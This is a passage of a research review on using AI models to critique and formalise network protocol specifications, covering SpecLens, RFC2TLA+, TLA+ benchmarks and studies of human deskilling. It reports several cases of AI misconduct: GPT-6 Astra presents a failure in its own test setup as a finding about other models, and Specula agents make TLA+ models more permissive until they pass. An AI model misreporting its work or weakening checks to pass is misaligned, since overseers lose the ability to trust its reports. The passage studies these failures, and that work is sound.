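SpecLens looks for omissions in a specification one procedure at a time, rather than asking a model to list everything that is missing. For each procedure, such as releasing a session, it collects the clauses that the procedure refers to and asks the model what triggers each step, what effect the step has, what order events must happen in, and whether an expected event must eventually happen. It asks about order only if operations can overlap, and it asks the last question only if a device could get stuck waiting or repeating itself.

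For each possible fault, SpecLens requires the model to describe how a device could reach that situation and give two to four behaviours that the text would allow. A program that uses no AI then compares these behaviours and discards the fault if no other device could detect the difference. This stops the model from deciding how serious its own findings are. SpecLens repeats the search until two runs in a row produce mostly faults it has already found.

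### What experts and tests confirmed

Using gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, SpecLens proposed 197 faults in 36 procedures from six protocols. For 40 of them, the researchers confirmed in the code of the two base-station programs that it handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the specifications, and both accepted 145. In total, 185 of the 197 proposed faults (94%) were supported.

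RFCScope's 23% came from a stricter test, in which inspectors also looked for signs that an omission was deliberate. SpecLens's experts accepted a proposal if nothing in the specification settled the case. They would probably have accepted RFCScope's report about "alpn or equivalent", a phrase that was deliberately left open. Dang and colleagues don't report consulting the committees that wrote the 5G specifications.

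The 145 proposals that both experts accepted were mostly forks:

| What the text leaves open | Gaps | Forks | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: whether any rule applies | 13 | 15 | A DNS query uses a value that has a meaning only in updates |
| Effect: what happens afterwards | 24 | 71 | One request gives two settings for the same data flow |
| Ordering: which event comes first | 0 | 17 | A base station may delete a connection before its last message arrives |
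| Eventuality: whether something must ever happen | 3 | 2 | No rule forces a device to send a periodic report |

Nearly two thirds are about effects. People drafting a protocol could prevent many of these by stating what state each message leaves the device in, what the device sends back and what it deletes.

The researchers also turned findings into differential tests, including some from two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAirInterface and srsRAN behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32, they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In 16, they ended up in different states, but the difference showed only in a later operation. In the other 12, they reported different information to other devices. The researchers reproduced six cases on a working test network.

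These tests show that the faults can have real consequences, but some of the 60 differences are partly due to unfinished software. In one, OpenAirInterface had no code for handling a failure. In another, srsRAN had only a placeholder where it should have applied a filter. A clearer specification wouldn't have supplied the missing code in either case. Dang and colleagues also don't say how many findings they tested, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the 60 differences.

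The researchers couldn't measure recall, but the overlap between the three small models' findings gives a hint. All three models found only 5–17% of the faults that any of them found, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings. At least two models found 28–54%, so only one model found each of the rest, roughly half or more. Each model had stopped because it was finding little that was new, yet the others found faults it had missed, so a fourth model would probably find more.

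A working group that wants to miss as little as possible could therefore run several models and check everything any of them reports. Dang and colleagues suggest that a group short of time could read only what all the models agree on, though they don't measure how much this would improve precision.

### What two stronger models did unaided

The researchers then gave whole specifications to two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with a simple request to report every underspecification. The models could decide how to work and write their own scripts. Both now have successors. Together they reported 530 findings:

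| What the finding turned out to be | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine underspecification | 244 | 46% |
| Something optional, mistaken for a gap | 96 | 18% |
| A policy choice left open on purpose | 89 | 17% |
| A case involving a malformed message | 38 | 7% |
| A rule that another document supplies | 30 | 6% |
| An editorial slip or wrong reference | 27 | 5% |
| A duplicate | 6 | 1% |

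In 185 findings, the models reported as faults what the standard leaves open on purpose, including optional features and policy choices. In one, a model called the rules for prioritizing traffic incomplete, even though it quoted the clause that leaves them to the network operator. Accuracy varied a lot by protocol. In E2AP, 62 of 97 findings were genuine, but in F1AP only 20 of 86 were.

The comparison between 94% and 46% is somewhat unfair to the unaided models. SpecLens records a guess about whether a fork is deliberate but keeps the fork either way, and its experts judged only whether the text settled the case. If all 185 deliberate choices counted as valid, the unaided models' precision would be 81%. The 27 editorial slips were also real mistakes, similar to those RFCScope's developers got verified as errata.

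The request may also have misled the models. It described an underspecification as a point where two products could both follow the specification and still behave differently. Freedom that a specification deliberately leaves to implementers also fits that description, so the models were partly doing what the researchers had asked.

The team searched the unaided models' reports for 36 of SpecLens's findings from four procedures to see what the models had missed. A finding counted as fully recovered only if a reviewer could have used the model's version in place of SpecLens's.

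| | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 17 | 7 |
| Better of the two for each finding | 14 | 17 | 5 |

When a model recovered a finding only partly, it usually identified the right feature but not the exact step where the rule was missing. A reviewer would have had to find that step before deciding whether the complaint was right. Claude Opus 5 fully recovered every finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did.

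The researchers looked for SpecLens's findings in the models' reports but don't report how many of the models' 244 genuine findings SpecLens missed, so this comparison doesn't show which approach has higher recall. They also built SpecLens and judged the unaided models by its definition of a fault.

Dang and colleagues argue that stronger models won't make their method unnecessary, because the models lack a standard for deciding what counts as a fault. The 185 findings about deliberate choices fit that explanation. But a more careful request might supply much of that standard, and the study didn't test one on the stronger models.

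### Order and timing

Some faults appear only when a critic considers several steps together. When a base station ends a phone's connection, it deletes its record of the phone and sends a last message, which may redirect the phone. The specification doesn't set the order of these two steps. OpenAirInterface can delete the record after 100 milliseconds whether or not the message has got through. srsRAN waits until it receives confirmation or 120 milliseconds pass. On a busy network, a phone connected through OpenAirInterface might never receive its redirection.

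An AI critic that reads the two instructions separately will find nothing wrong with either. Dang and colleagues found that models given a simple request tended to look at individual steps. They often reported, for one optional field after another, that the text didn't cover the case where the field was missing.

An AI judge classified 58% of SpecLens's findings as involving several steps, compared with 42% of the findings from simple requests. Using a larger model with simple requests didn't raise that share. When the team tried three sizes of the same OpenAI model, two AI judges put it at 37% and 44% for the smallest and 30% and 33% for the largest. With SpecLens, the share was at least 50% for both of those sizes.

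These are shares of what the models reported, not of the faults that exist. SpecLens's own labels give a much lower figure, with only 22 of the 145 accepted proposals concerning ordering or eventuality. The AI judges used a broader definition that included late and duplicate messages. SpecLens probably looks at sequences of events more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

SpecLens uses state machines that record the order of events but not how long they take, so they can't express a rule that a device must reply within three seconds.

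A working group could use a model checker to verify the order of events in a small part of a protocol. Modelling a whole 5G protocol faithfully takes too much work, but the group could use an AI critic's findings to choose which part to model.

### Rules in other documents

In 30 of the 530 findings, the unaided models reported a rule as missing when the specification had delegated it to another document. In one finding, a model described the handling of a failed connection path as undefined, even though it quoted the clause that pointed to the procedure.

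Critics that read one document at a time can also miss real faults, such as the wrong prefix limit in RFC 7598.

SpecLens follows references within a 5G specification but not between specifications. Dang and colleagues point out that it therefore can't find faults in how two documents fit together. For instance, one document might require a device to report an error and leave the recovery to a second document, which covers recovery only from errors the device detected itself. Each document would look complete, but neither would specify how to recover from an error the device didn't detect.

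Giving the critic more documents would help with both problems, but it would also give the critic more text to misread and people more to check. The rules for DNS are spread across dozens of RFCs, so the researchers had to make sure that no related RFC closed an apparent gap before they could call it a gap.

### Deliberate choices

Standards writers often leave a choice open because they expect new technology or because companies have different needs. A critic can sometimes tell from the text that this was deliberate, as with the clause that left traffic priority to the operator. Misreading such a clause is a plain mistake that a second AI check might catch.

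In other cases the reason for an omission exists only in an old email or somebody's memory, so no critic can find it in the specification. A working group could avoid many of these false positives by stating in the document that it is leaving a choice open. This would also help engineers, who can't always tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten one.

A report about a deliberate choice can still be useful, because the group may have left something open years ago without expecting the incompatible products that resulted. Dang and colleagues think people have to decide whether to close a fork or just document it.

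### Whether a design is worth having

A specification can be complete and consistent and still describe a protocol that nobody needs. Testing whether AI critics can judge this is harder, because there is no missing rule to point to and experts often disagree.

The closest evidence comes from another field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was very confident and scored one proposal clearly higher.

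The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two that had searched the 5G specifications unaided and were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

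Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimated probability of a preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

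The human scores aren't a perfect standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models' effort was also too low to produce a considered opinion.

A research proposal resembles an early Internet-Draft in that readers of both have to judge whether a problem matters and whether the plan is likely to work before anyone has tried it. But a working group can also ask which companies would build the protocol and what it would replace, and it can discuss the design for months. TASTE gives a reason not to let an AI critic choose between two protocol designs. It provides little evidence about how well AI critics find gaps, which a reviewer can check against the text.

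### Models judging their own work

When an editor asks an AI critic whether its suggested wording is better than the working group's, the critic may favour its own, a tendency known as self-preference bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

Models can also overlook faults in their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found this when it tested six models on tasks its staff normally do. None met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

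An earlier round of Epoch's tests in October had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup.

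People have to judge whether Epoch's articles and research plans do their job, and the same is true of specifications. But a specification has a narrower purpose, and engineers can test parts of it by building products. An AI's preference for its own work matters most when an editor asks which of two technically correct wordings is clearer. If the AI reports that a release command has no rule for a session that has ended, a reviewer can check the claim without relying on the AI's taste.

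An editor who wants an AI's opinion on two wordings could leave out who wrote them and ask twice, reversing the order the second time. That would deal with the order bias that Baig and colleagues found, but a model might still favour its own style even in unlabelled text.

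## What goes wrong in specifications that AI writes

A formal specification can be clear and consistent and still allow results that nobody wants. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to specify what a sorting program must do, and the AI writes only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. For the input 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 3 obeys this rule, but so does 7, 8, 9. An empty list obeys it too, since it contains no numbers in the wrong order. The AI could then write a program that always returns an empty list and correctly prove in Lean that the program meets its specification.

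The missing rule is that every number must appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input. More obvious repairs are still too weak. If the output only has to be as long as the input, 0, 0, 0 still passes. If it must also contain the same values, a program could still turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2.

Engineers can search for this kind of weakness by asking a tool for two outputs that the specification allows for the same input. A list of numbers has only one correct sorted order, so a second answer means a rule is missing. The search is less conclusive for a protocol, because protocols deliberately allow some differences.

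An implementation can also satisfy a protocol rule trivially, as with the empty list. For example, a mail server that never shows anyone any mail satisfies the rule that only logged-in users may see their mail.

AI authors also add plausible rules that nobody decided on, fill gaps with what they learned in training, and write models that pass a checker but describe a different system. Much of the evidence comes from AI translating existing documents or programs into formal notation, because researchers can compare the result with the original.

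### Turning RFCs into checkable models

*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns an RFC into a TLA+ model. The tool gives the language model GPT-5.1 about 30 sentences of the RFC at a time, along with related passages from elsewhere in the document. GPT-5.1 goes through the text three times. It first lists the states each computer can be in, then adds the transitions (the messages and events that move a computer from one state to another). Finally, it adds invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as that a mail server handles requests for mail only after the user has logged in.

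The AI builds the model with 22 small commands, such as one that adds a state, rather than writing TLA+. An ordinary program rejects any command that refers to something undefined, and another converts the result to TLA+. A model checker then looks for broken invariants and for deadlocks, in which no computer can take another step. If it finds a problem, the AI receives the sequence of events that caused it and has up to three rounds to correct the model. The AI can also report that the RFC is at fault.

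Ding and colleagues compared the results with models that people had written for the same 14 RFCs. Of the states the AI wrote, 97% matched a state in the human models, and it missed only 2% of the human models' states. The AI did worse on transitions. It found 84% of those in the human models, but only 49% of the transitions it wrote had a match there.

That 49% is probably too low, because the human-written models were incomplete. For NNTP, a protocol for reading newsgroups, people had written 16 transitions and the AI wrote 201. The human-written model allowed the commands only in a fixed order, although the RFC lets a client send them in any order. Ding and colleagues found that many of the AI's unmatched transitions were correct, but they don't say how many, so it isn't clear how often the AI invented one.

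The researchers also planted faults in the RFCs to see whether checking the AI's models would reveal them. In one version of each RFC, they deleted sentences about how a server responds, so that a client could wait forever. In another, they added a way to skip a required step such as logging in. They ran the tool three times on each version, and the model checker found the fault in 69 of 84 runs. It also reported errors in 6 of 42 runs on the original RFCs. Some of those reports may have been useful, since the RFC for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, doesn't fully specify what a client should do if the server closes a data connection too early.

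In some of the 15 runs that missed a planted fault, the AI had left the faulty passage out of its model. In others, its invariants were too weak to rule out the fault, the same mistake as in the sorting example.

With all the restrictions on the AI in place, the tool gave the right verdict in 83% of runs, either passing an original RFC or finding the planted fault. When GPT-5.1 wrote TLA+ freely, fewer than half of its specifications were valid and only 12% of runs gave the right verdict. When it used the commands but had no rounds of correction, 93% of its specifications were valid but only 31% of runs gave the right verdict, so most of these specifications were well formed but wrong about the RFC.

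### Reciting a protocol from memory

An AI that already knows a protocol may write the specification from memory and overlook what the document says. Ding and colleagues saw this with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes. In the altered RFC, each side had to receive a "keepalive" message before it could send one, so neither could ever send one. DeepSeek's version left out this circular wait, and the model checker found no deadlock. An engineer relying on that check would have wrongly concluded that the document was sound.

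To reduce the effect of memory, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write RFCs for three made-up protocols and planted faults in those too. RFC2TLA+ found the fault in 16 of 18 runs (89%), compared with 82% for the real RFCs. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but one would expect it if memory had hidden some of the faults in the real RFCs.

AI can make the same mistake when it describes a program. In *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, published by the operating-systems research association SIGOPS, a team recalls asking Claude to specify part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Etcd uses a well-known method called Raft to keep the copies in agreement. Claude's specification had valid syntax, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but the team noticed that it closely resembled the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper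 and had very little to do with Etcd.

Claude Sonnet made a subtler mistake in its specification of ZooKeeper, in which servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one. The specification kept both, a pattern common in textbooks, so a later count could include a vote that the server had withdrawn. Keeping both votes would look reasonable to a reader who didn't know the code.

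### What models believe and what the RFC says

Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *RFCLLM*, tested how well eight language models understood 16 protocols. Their 1,482 questions asked, for example, which state a computer enters after a certain event. The models answered with a clean table of the protocol's rules, with RFC passages that people had selected, with passages that an AI had selected, or with no text at all. These are the average scores of the eight models:

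| What the model had to work out | Clean table | Passages chosen by people | Passages chosen by AI | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next state and resulting actions | 95% | 52% | 42% | 38% |
| What causes a given change of state | 86% | 24% | 18% | 16% |
| The previous state | 75% | 41% | 33% | 29% |
| Every route between two states | 65% | 23% | 22% | 18% |

The models could usually apply a rule given in a table, but they did much worse when they had to work out the rule from the RFC's prose, even when people had picked out the right passages. When AI chose the passages, the models did only slightly better than from memory. A model's answer about a well-known protocol may therefore depend more on its training than on the document it is given.

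Some of the low scores reflect strict marking. For instance, a model that gave only one of two necessary conditions got no credit. The models are also old (the best was Claude Sonnet 4.5), and newer ones may read RFCs better. But strict marking and older models can't easily explain the drop from 95% to 52%, because the same models answered the same questions in both cases.

Chen and colleagues also give an example of an RFC that is itself ambiguous. The standard for SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between two computers, in one situation tells a computer to reply with "the same parameters" it sent earlier. A reasonable reader could apply this to the wrong one of two security tags, and a product built that way would let an attacker inject forged packets. An AI that translates the sentence into a formal model has to pick one tag. Engineers who read only the model would see a definite rule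 and have no reason to suspect that the English was ambiguous.

### Finding the AI's mistakes with real programs

Engineers can test an AI's description of a protocol against products that already use the protocol. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* with a tool called ParCleanse. It uses GPT-4o, now a very old model, to extract message formats from RFCs, including each message's fields and their allowed values.

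For nine protocols, the AI found every message type and 95% of the field names. It found 82% of the rules about a single field but only 44% of the rules that link several fields, and 27% of the linking rules it wrote were wrong. It got none of TCP's four linking rules right. An RFC may explain such a rule only indirectly or spread it over several sections, much as the limit on prefix length in RFC 7598 depended on another document.

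For each rule in the extracted format, ParCleanse then creates one test message that obeys the rule and another that breaks only that rule, and sends both to a program. In the Babel routing protocol, for example, a router's ID can't be zero. ParCleanse sent the FRRouting software one message with an ID of 1 and another with an ID of 0, and FRRouting accepted both.

A mismatch like this could mean that the program has a bug or that the AI misread the RFC. Because ParCleanse records which section each rule came from, the AI can reread that section to decide which. The AI did this for most of the 90 mismatches in the study, though ParCleanse automatically counted the four crashes as program bugs. In total, ParCleanse attributed 79 mismatches to the programs and 11 to errors in its own format, and it used those 11 to correct the format. Zheng and colleagues checked all 90 verdicts and found three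 mistakes, all mismatches that the AI had wrongly attributed to the program.

The tests are less likely to reveal a rule that the AI left out, because ParCleanse doesn't generate messages designed to break that rule. The omission shows up only if a supposedly valid message happens to break the rule and the program rejects the message. If the program's developers overlooked the same rule, the program accepts the message and the test doesn't reveal the omission.

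### Specifications that run but are wrong

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, created a benchmark in which AI writes TLA+ models of eleven pieces of real software, from simple locks to Etcd. It gives each model four scores, and SIGOPS has published newer results for 11 language models:

| Score | What it measures | Newer results |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the text is valid TLA+ | Close to 100% for most |
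| Runtime | How much of it the model checker can run without errors | 30–92% |
| Conformance | How well it matches recorded runs of the real program | About 46% on average for leading models |
| Invariants | How many of the benchmark's required properties hold | About 41% on average for leading models |

The invariant score alone would reward a model that does nothing, which never enters a bad state. The conformance score guards against this by checking that the model can do what the real program did. A blog review of the benchmark, *SysMoBench* (2026), raises the possibility that conformance also penalises good specifications. A good specification leaves out irrelevant detail, so an AI that copies the code line by line might score higher than one that explains the design.

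These scores are for language models without specialised tools. The team behind the benchmark has since built Specula, a system of AI agents that test and repair their own specifications. SIGOPS reports that Specula gets perfect scores for conformance and invariants.

In SysMoBench, the AI has a program to copy. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to drafting, writing a TLA+ specification from an English description. The best model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications were correct. That rose to 26% when the researchers told it which names the model checker would look for. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Thiruvathukal, Läufer and Abuhamad, 2026), an earlier test of 30 models, found that at most 8.6% of the specifications were correct.

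Calling even the 16% correct is generous, because the model checker confirms only that certain named properties hold. The AI writes the definitions of those properties, so a specification can pass with a property that rules nothing out. Bisharat and colleagues rechecked one set of AI-written specifications with two added requirements. Each specification had to leave its starting state, and its properties had to exclude some behaviour. The pass rate fell from 10.0% to 1.7%.

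Other benchmarks measure different skills. VERINA and CLEVER test AI on verified programs in Lean, which are much smaller than a system like Etcd. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can prove or disprove statements about existing TLA+ specifications, so the AI doesn't have to write any. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, succeeded on 44.3% of those tasks within three attempts.

### Loosening a model until it passes

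An AI that revises a specification until it passes a check may fix the mistake or weaken the requirement that exposed it. In one run of RFC2TLA+, the AI wrote a requirement that an email client and server end their session at the same moment. The model checker found a case in which one had finished while the other was still waiting for a message, and the AI deleted the requirement. The deletion was right because the RFC allows that delay, but deleting a correct requirement would also have stopped the model checker from reporting an error.

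*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents making harmful changes of this kind. The system records what a real program does and checks that a TLA+ model of the program can do the same. When a model fails this check, agents tend to make it more permissive. For example, an agent can make a recorded election fit by letting every server vote for any candidate, even though the real program has strict voting rules.

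In another case, an agent was repairing a model of Kudu, a data-storage system whose servers keep identical logs. The agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The repaired model matched the recorded runs, but a delayed message could now erase an entry that the servers had already agreed to keep. Specula detected this with a second check, which requires that the servers' agreed entries always match. The correct repair was to overwrite entries only when they conflict.

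The two checks complement each other because they catch opposite errors. A model that is too strict can't reproduce the recorded runs, and one that is too loose will probably break an invariant. Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 pieces of software and found 249 bugs, so its models were close enough to the real programs to be useful. But a protocol that nobody has built yet has no recorded runs, so its model can only be checked against the invariants.

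### Whether people notice

Cheng and colleagues call human review of AI-written specifications "not only expensive but also unreliable" and give this as a reason to automate it. For example, Claude's Etcd specification looked right to them at first, even though they knew TLA+ and the Raft paper well. They later noticed the problem, but a reviewer who had never read the Raft paper's appendix might not have.

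The human-written models used to judge AI can also contain mistakes. The TCP model that Ding and colleagues used lacked a transition for ending a connection, although the RFC describes it. Chen and colleagues found errors and omissions in the same collection of human-written models and corrected them before testing their language models. A reviewer relying on the uncorrected versions would have marked some of the AI's correct transitions as wrong.

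The ParCleanse study gives a rough idea of how long a careful review takes. Two of its authors, both with more than three years' experience of network protocols, wrote the correct formats by hand, which took half an hour for the simplest protocols and six hours for BGP. Comparing the AI's version with theirs then took about fifteen minutes per protocol. A working group reviewing an AI's draft wouldn't have a correct version to compare it with, so looking for missing rules could take nearly as long as writing the format. RFC2TLA+'s models are also much longer than these formats, averaging 710 lines of TLA+.

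### Translating a document and designing a protocol

AI-written models aren't always worse than human ones. The AI's model of NNTP, for example, was more complete. Cheng and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written TLA+ models for SysMoBench. The models differed in structure and completeness, but the AI's captured the essential behaviour and reproduced known bugs in five systems. Both comparisons used formal models, which a computer can run. To compare two versions of a standard in English, researchers would also have to find out whether engineers who read each version build products that work together.

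Translation tests show whether an AI can find hundreds of rules in a long text and keep them consistent. An author needs the same skill, because a working group's decisions may be scattered across years of emails and meeting notes. An AI that misses 16% of the transitions in a finished RFC would probably miss some of those decisions too.

But a translator starts with a document in which people have already made most of the choices, so these tests can't show whether an AI would choose good rules for a new protocol or recognise a question it should leave to the working group.

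Ding and colleagues suggest using RFC2TLA+ to help people draft new RFCs, partly because an AI can't have memorised a protocol that doesn't exist yet. RFC2TLA+'s results on the made-up protocols support this. But those protocols were completely specified and had only 5 to 10 states, whereas an early Internet-Draft may leave out half of what engineers need to know. An AI could still fill the gaps with rules from the most similar protocol in its training data.

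A working group could guard against this by borrowing ParCleanse's method of linking each rule to its source. The group would keep a list of its decisions, and the AI would have to name the decision behind every rule it wrote. In a new version of RFC 7728, the rule for an early pause would link to the group's decision about the sequence number. If the AI couldn't name a decision, the editor would know the rule was the AI's own idea and could ask the group about it. The AI might still cite a decision that doesn't support the rule, so someone would have to check the links.

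## Whether people still understand a specification that AI only criticised

If every rule in a specification links to a decision, an editor can trace where the rule came from, but may still not know why the working group decided that way or what the rule means for a case nobody discussed. One of the main arguments for keeping AI to criticism is that people who write a specification themselves have to work out each case, and they still have that knowledge when someone needs it later.

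An editor who worked out RFC 7728's rule for an early pause would know why zero is wrong. That editor could defend the rule in a meeting, help an engineer whose product fails when the count wraps around, and revise the rule if a later protocol used longer sequence numbers. An editor who accepted the same sentence from an AI might not know the reason for it.

Working with AI could cost people three different things:

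| Possible loss | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of this document | An editor can't explain why the number isn't zero | Ask about a case the text doesn't mention, with no AI available |
| General skill | An editor can no longer spot a missing case in any protocol | Compare people's unaided work before and after months of AI use |
| The habit of checking one's own work | An editor could spot the case but doesn't look, because the critic will | See how carefully people check when they expect a critic to follow |

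An experienced editor who accepts an AI's draft keeps her skill but may not understand the draft. An editor who writes and understands every clause might still stop rereading them because an AI will check them. So writing the text helps most with understanding, but an AI critic could weaken the habit of checking.

### Experiments with people writing specifications

No published experiment appears to have tested this on a real standard. A good test would have some editors write a specification with an AI critic while others revised an AI's draft, then question both groups about their specifications weeks later, without letting them use AI.

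The closest studies are of students using AI to help write specifications. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 undergraduates who had spent seven weeks learning the B-method, a formal language for describing a system's states and operations. Each student wrote one specification alone, then one of similar difficulty with ChatGPT. The second specifications were no more correct than the first, and the students who trusted ChatGPT least tended to do better. Distrust may have made them check more, or the better students may have been able to see its mistakes. The students used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Nobody tested what they understood afterwards.

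AI helped much more in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), in which students wrote specifications and verified programs in the Dafny language. Their average grade was 17.39 with AI and 9.36 without. One student scored zero on the problem done alone and 19, nearly full marks, on the one done with AI, but had little confidence in the AI-assisted solution. AI may not have reduced this student's understanding, since the student couldn't solve the other problem at all.

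Readers may not notice what they have failed to understand. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated formal specifications for 14 functions and found the AI-written ones about as helpful for understanding a program as the reference versions, but nobody tested the students' understanding. Someone could rate a readable sorting rule highly without noticing that it also allows an empty list.

### When AI does the work

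In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report an experiment in which professional programmers learned less about a new tool when they could use AI. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of the group could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole answer, while the others had only the instructions and web searches.

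Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and it hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
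|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The four people who used AI to check their work scored lowest. This is weak evidence against using AI as a critic, because they also let the AI solve the problems it found, and they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling. The two highest scorers had AI write the code, so AI drafting doesn't always prevent understanding. With groups this small, either result could easily be due to chance.

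The programmers without AI also received a kind of criticism, because Python reported errors when they ran faulty code, and they had to work out the fixes themselves. They encountered a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped them learn. An editor would have similar work to do if an AI critic reported a missing case without proposing wording.

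Programmers who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so an editor who retypes an AI's clause probably won't understand it any better than one who pastes it.

The quiz followed a task of at most 35 minutes, so it can't show what people would remember after months of work on a protocol. The programmers were also learning a tool that others had designed, whereas the editors of a new standard may have designed it themselves.

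In a larger trial, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared AI that gives answers with AI that gives hints among nearly a thousand high-school students, as reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms in Turkey, with four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

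KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares students who practised with one of two chatbots with students who practised without AI. Those who used an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse grades when they later worked alone. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, but only matched the students who had practised without AI when they later worked alone.

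This is the best evidence that leaving the work to people protects what they learn, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help and then tested everyone without it. But the hints only prevented the harm, since students who got them did much better in practice yet learned no more than students who had worked alone.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that AI users, even high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning. If editors are too optimistic as well, a working group can't find out whether they understand a specification just by asking them.

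A maths tutor's hint leads to an answer the teacher already knows. A new protocol may have no agreed answer yet, so an editor who gets a critic's report may have more to work out than the students in the trial did. The editor is also likely to be an expert with a reason to care about the result. Both differences could make AI criticism better for the editor's understanding than the trial suggests, but nobody has measured this.

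### Doctors who lose their AI

Some doctors use an AI that only points things out. In a colonoscopy, they search the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. The doctor decides whether the AI is right and what to do.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. In the three months before their four centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, this fell to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

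Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI helped them. If they are right, the doctors lost the habit of checking despite their decades of experience.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme, and busier doctors may miss more. The mix of patients also changed, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

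Even with the AI on, the doctors found precancerous polyps in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it, which makes the result harder to interpret. They may have become so much less careful that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the extra work may have lowered their detection rate both with and without the AI. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

A trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

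| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Like the students with the hint-giving chatbot, the less experienced doctors did better with AI and then showed no clear benefit without it. Their final figure looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The researchers had expected the improvement to last.

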